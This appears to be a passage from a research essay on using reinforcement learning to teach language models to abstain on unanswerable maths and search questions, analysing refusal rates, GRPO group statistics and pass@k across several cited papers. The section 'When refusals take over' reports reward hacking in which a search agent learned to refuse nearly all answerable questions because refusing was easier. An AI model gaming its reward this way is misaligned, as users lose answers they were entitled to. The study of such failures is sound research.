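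Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have failed at 10% unanswerable problems because the run was too short, rather than because it started with too few refusals. Going from 10% to 30% triples the number of chances to refuse, which has about the same effect as tripling the starting refusal rate. In the idealised case above, a run that needs 300 steps before refusals rise sharply at 10% would need only 100 at 30%. With a limit of 200 steps, the first run would look like a complete failure and the second like a success.

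The published starting rates can't confirm this. Shi and colleagues put all four models' averages between 0 and 0.2, so their rates on SUM-like problems could still differ tenfold or even a hundredfold. The two base models also differ in size, in how heavily their pretraining concentrated on maths, and in maximum response length during training (8,000 tokens for the larger model and 3,000 for the smaller).

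One result suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was able to write "I don't know" in the required format. After training with the 10% mixture, it refused 35% of the factual SelfAware questions but only 1% of the maths problems in the SUM test. After training with no unanswerable problems, it refused 16% of the SelfAware questions.

Another explanation concerns the answerable problems. Refusing an unanswerable problem earns 1 instead of 0. Refusing an answerable one gives up the chance of a correct answer, which costs a on average if the model solves a share a of them. Let f be the share of unanswerable problems in the mixture, p the abstention rate and q the false abstention rate. If one common tendency controls both rates and both are small, training pushes refusals up overall only when

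p / q > a(1 − f) / f

Suppose the model solves 40% of the answerable problems:

| Unanswerable problems | How many times as often the model must refuse them as answerable ones |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.4 |

If a model refuses answerable and unanswerable problems equally often, training at 10% tends to push it towards answering everything. At 30%, the push reverses, and the model has many refusals to learn from about when refusing is rewarded. This matches the results well. No model learned much at 1%, some learned at 10% and others did not, and both base models learned at 30%. On this account, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at 10% because its early refusals were already more selective, or because it learned to separate the two kinds of problem sooner.

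The calculation is rough. A model that mostly refuses problems it would have got wrong loses less than *a* by refusing, which lowers the required ratio. Also, a single tendency need not control both rates for long.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 600 steps with the 10% mixture would help to decide between the explanations, since it would give the model as many unanswerable problems as 200 steps with the 30% mixture. Refusals should eventually rise sharply if a low starting rate was the obstacle, but fall towards zero and stay there if the answerable problems were suppressing them. Researchers should also measure both rates on the training problems beforehand, using several thousand samples, because finding zero refusals in n samples only puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate.

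### Refusing is easier to reinforce than explaining

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse unanswerable problems and identify what was missing. The prompt invited the model to put "I don't know" in a box and then ask for the missing information or explain the problem. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples written by a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

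On an unanswerable problem, refusing earned 0.3, and refusing with a correct explanation earned 1. Refusing an answerable problem cost 1. Liang and colleagues also left out each stage in turn, and tested the results on questions from maths, medicine and other fields:

| Training | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and explained correctly | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
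| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Supervised examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone made refusals common, but correct explanations stayed rare. This may be because few groups of rollouts contained a correct explanation at the start. On the maths questions, which are closest to the training problems, the starting checkpoint refused 6.4% of the unanswerable ones and gave a correct explanation for 0.8%. The run sampled five rollouts per problem. By the group formula, about 28% of groups would contain a refusal at those rates, but only 4% would contain a correct explanation.

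Explanations that earned the full reward were probably even rarer. A strict checking model decided which explanations to reward during training, while a more lenient one, o4-mini, produced the test figures. In a sample of 174 explanations, the strict checker accepted only 59 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted. If the same proportion held at the start of training, about 0.3% of responses earned the full reward, and 1.5% of groups contained one. Liang and colleagues also give sparse rewards as a reason for fine-tuning first.

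The group formula may apply only loosely, because the paper describes its method as GRPO but its settings list the kind of advantage estimate that PPO uses.

Before training, the checkpoint refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones across the whole test. On the maths questions, it refused 6.4% of the unanswerable ones and 4.5% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely distinguished the two. Reinforcement learning alone raised correct refusals and lowered false ones, although I would have expected trouble from my simple ratio for a common tendency. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model to separate the two kinds of problem even when its initial refusals are nearly indiscriminate, at least when 30% of the problems are unanswerable and false refusals are penalised.

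### Inserting abstentions that the model wouldn't sample

If a model almost never abstains, researchers can also add abstentions directly to the groups of responses used in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mem-π* with a model that writes short hints for a separate AI agent. The model starts with one of two special tokens, for writing a hint or for abstaining. If it abstains, the agent works without a hint. Either choice earns a reward if the agent completes its task. Abstaining here means that a hint wouldn't help, rather than that a premise is missing, but the difficulty of sampling enough abstentions is the same.

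Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on examples that always contained a hint. They expected that ordinary sampling from this model might produce groups with no abstentions, so they built every group of four from one forced abstention and three hints. Each group therefore contains both kinds of response to compare, whatever the value of p.

They also set the two new tokens to have nearly equal probabilities, so the model began by abstaining about half of the time. On web-browsing tasks, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps and ended at 34%. In a comparison run without this adjustment, the abstain token started near zero and rose slowly to about 21%. If that run kept the forced abstentions, every group had an abstention to compare, and the slow rise would show that raising a very small probability takes many updates even then.

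Using ordinary GRPO, without the forced abstentions, lowered the agent's success on web-browsing tasks from 43.1% to 38.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to most groups lacking a comparison between abstaining and not abstaining. If this version also started with a 50% abstention rate, that can't have been true at first, because 87.5% of groups of four would contain both decisions. It could become true later, as the model grows more certain about particular tasks. The finished model abstained on about 13% of the hardest tasks, and at that rate only 43% of groups of four would contain both decisions.

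### When refusals take over

Training can also make a model abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The agents could finish with a reply such as "not enough information". Some runs applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls training "from scratch". Others first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 search transcripts from a stronger model (a "cold start").

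They mixed unanswerable questions into the training data and then measured refusals on test questions with known answers:

| Unanswerable training questions | Refusals, from scratch | Accuracy, from scratch | Refusals, cold start | Accuracy, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

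Training with the same share of unanswerable questions made one model refuse half of the test questions but barely affected the other. Their starting refusal rates may partly explain the difference. The less affected model refused 0.0% of the test questions after fine-tuning on transcripts without refusals, so few of its early groups of sampled answers can have contained a refusal. Supervised examples can therefore lower the refusal rate at which reinforcement learning starts, as well as raise it.

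The true rate behind that 0.0% was above zero, however. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a small fixed reward for refusing any question, whether or not it had an answer. With a reward of 0.2, the cold-start model came to refuse 23.9% of the test questions.

Under the same scheme, the model trained from scratch learned to refuse 99.9% of the test questions and answered none correctly, even though the reward was only 0.05 for refusing and 1 for a correct answer. Without any reward for refusing, it had learned to answer 49.3% correctly, so answering would eventually have brought about ten times as much reward.

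Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and note that refusing is much easier than searching. Group normalisation may add to the problem. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give wrong answers and one refuses for a reward of 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so the refusal has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. Early in training, when the agent can't yet search well, many groups contain no correct answer, and each refusal in them is reinforced as strongly as if it had earned 1.

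Recovery is difficult once refusals dominate. If the model attempts an answer 0.1% of the time, the group formula implies that fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an attempt, and that attempt also has to be correct.

The proposed solution sets a separate reward for refusing each question. If the model's estimated success rate on a question is s, refusing it earns 1 − s^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the model gets right half the time earns about 0.13. The reward also falls when refusals in a batch exceed the expected level, and it can become negative. Trained from scratch with this scheme, the model refused 24.6% of the test questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

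### Does reinforcement learning only reweight what the model already samples?

The same sampling problem underlies a wider dispute about whether RLVR can teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For maths, they started from base models, including Qwen2.5 at three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, and used no worked examples in the prompts.

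The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it loses some rare solutions.

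Luck doesn't seem to explain much of the result, although a base model with 128 attempts may reach some right answers by chance. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On a competition exam, it had one for 5 of 6, after the researchers excluded an ambiguous case.

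*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that training can move this limit. Its method draws up to 256 samples per problem to find problems that a model rarely or never solves. In each of three rounds, it fine-tunes the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these problems and then applies GRPO. Averaged over five starting checkpoints, most of which had already been post-trained, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

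The paper also counts 538 problems that the starting checkpoints failed to solve in 256 attempts, of which 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved problems fell to 350, so another 38 must have gone from solvable to unsolved. These counts need some caution because they don't match the paper's percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86.

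The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that ordinary RLVR doesn't enable a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve given many attempts, and Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions can. The curriculum results depend on such solutions, so they don't show that reinforcement learning alone would have found the new solutions.

Even if reinforcement learning only reweights responses the base model already gives, as Yue and colleagues argue, it could raise abstention on a problem from 1% of responses to 90%. "I don't know" is also far easier to sample than the solution to a competition problem, especially when the prompt supplies the phrase. When Liang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2% without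 further training. Correct explanations rose from 0.6% to 44.4%. A few examples can therefore often overcome a starting rate near zero, but the abstention is then partly due to the examples and is weaker evidence about what pretraining produced.

### What pass@k means for abstention

Pass@k can be applied to underdetermined problems by counting abstention as the correct response. It then measures the share of problems on which at least one of k samples abstains. For a single problem, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the group formula with k in place of G. Pass@k at k = G estimates the share of groups that will contain an abstention to reinforce, while at k = 256 it shows whether the model can abstain on a problem at all. A model that abstains 1% of the time on every problem scores 92% at k = 256 but only 7.7% at k = 8, so a high score at large k does not mean that many groups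 will contain an abstention at the start of an ordinary run.

A more serious weakness of the measure is that a model can score well without recognising that a problem is underdetermined. The correct number in a maths problem is hard to guess, but the same few words are correct for every underdetermined problem. A program that always prints "unknown" scores 100% at k = 1, and a model that abstains at random on 5% of its responses scores nearly 100% at k = 256.

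Adding answerable problems doesn't solve this if a single success also counts as solving them. A model could write "unknown" in half its responses to every problem and attempt an answer in the other half. With enough samples, it would abstain at least once on each underdetermined problem and solve most of the answerable ones, even though missing information had no effect on its behaviour.

It works better to count abstentions on both kinds of problem and compare the results at the same k. Suppose a model abstains on 5% of its responses to underdetermined problems and 1% of its responses to their answerable originals:

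| k | At least one abstention, underdetermined | At least one abstention, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 | 34% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% |

The fivefold difference at k = 1 almost disappears by k = 256. For abstention, the comparison should therefore use small values of k, because large values hide the difference that matters most.

Another option is to count an abstention only if it correctly names what is missing, as Liang and colleagues do for explanations. In the problem about Lena's notebooks and pen, the response would have to mention the price of a notebook. The program that always prints "unknown" would then score 0% at every k.
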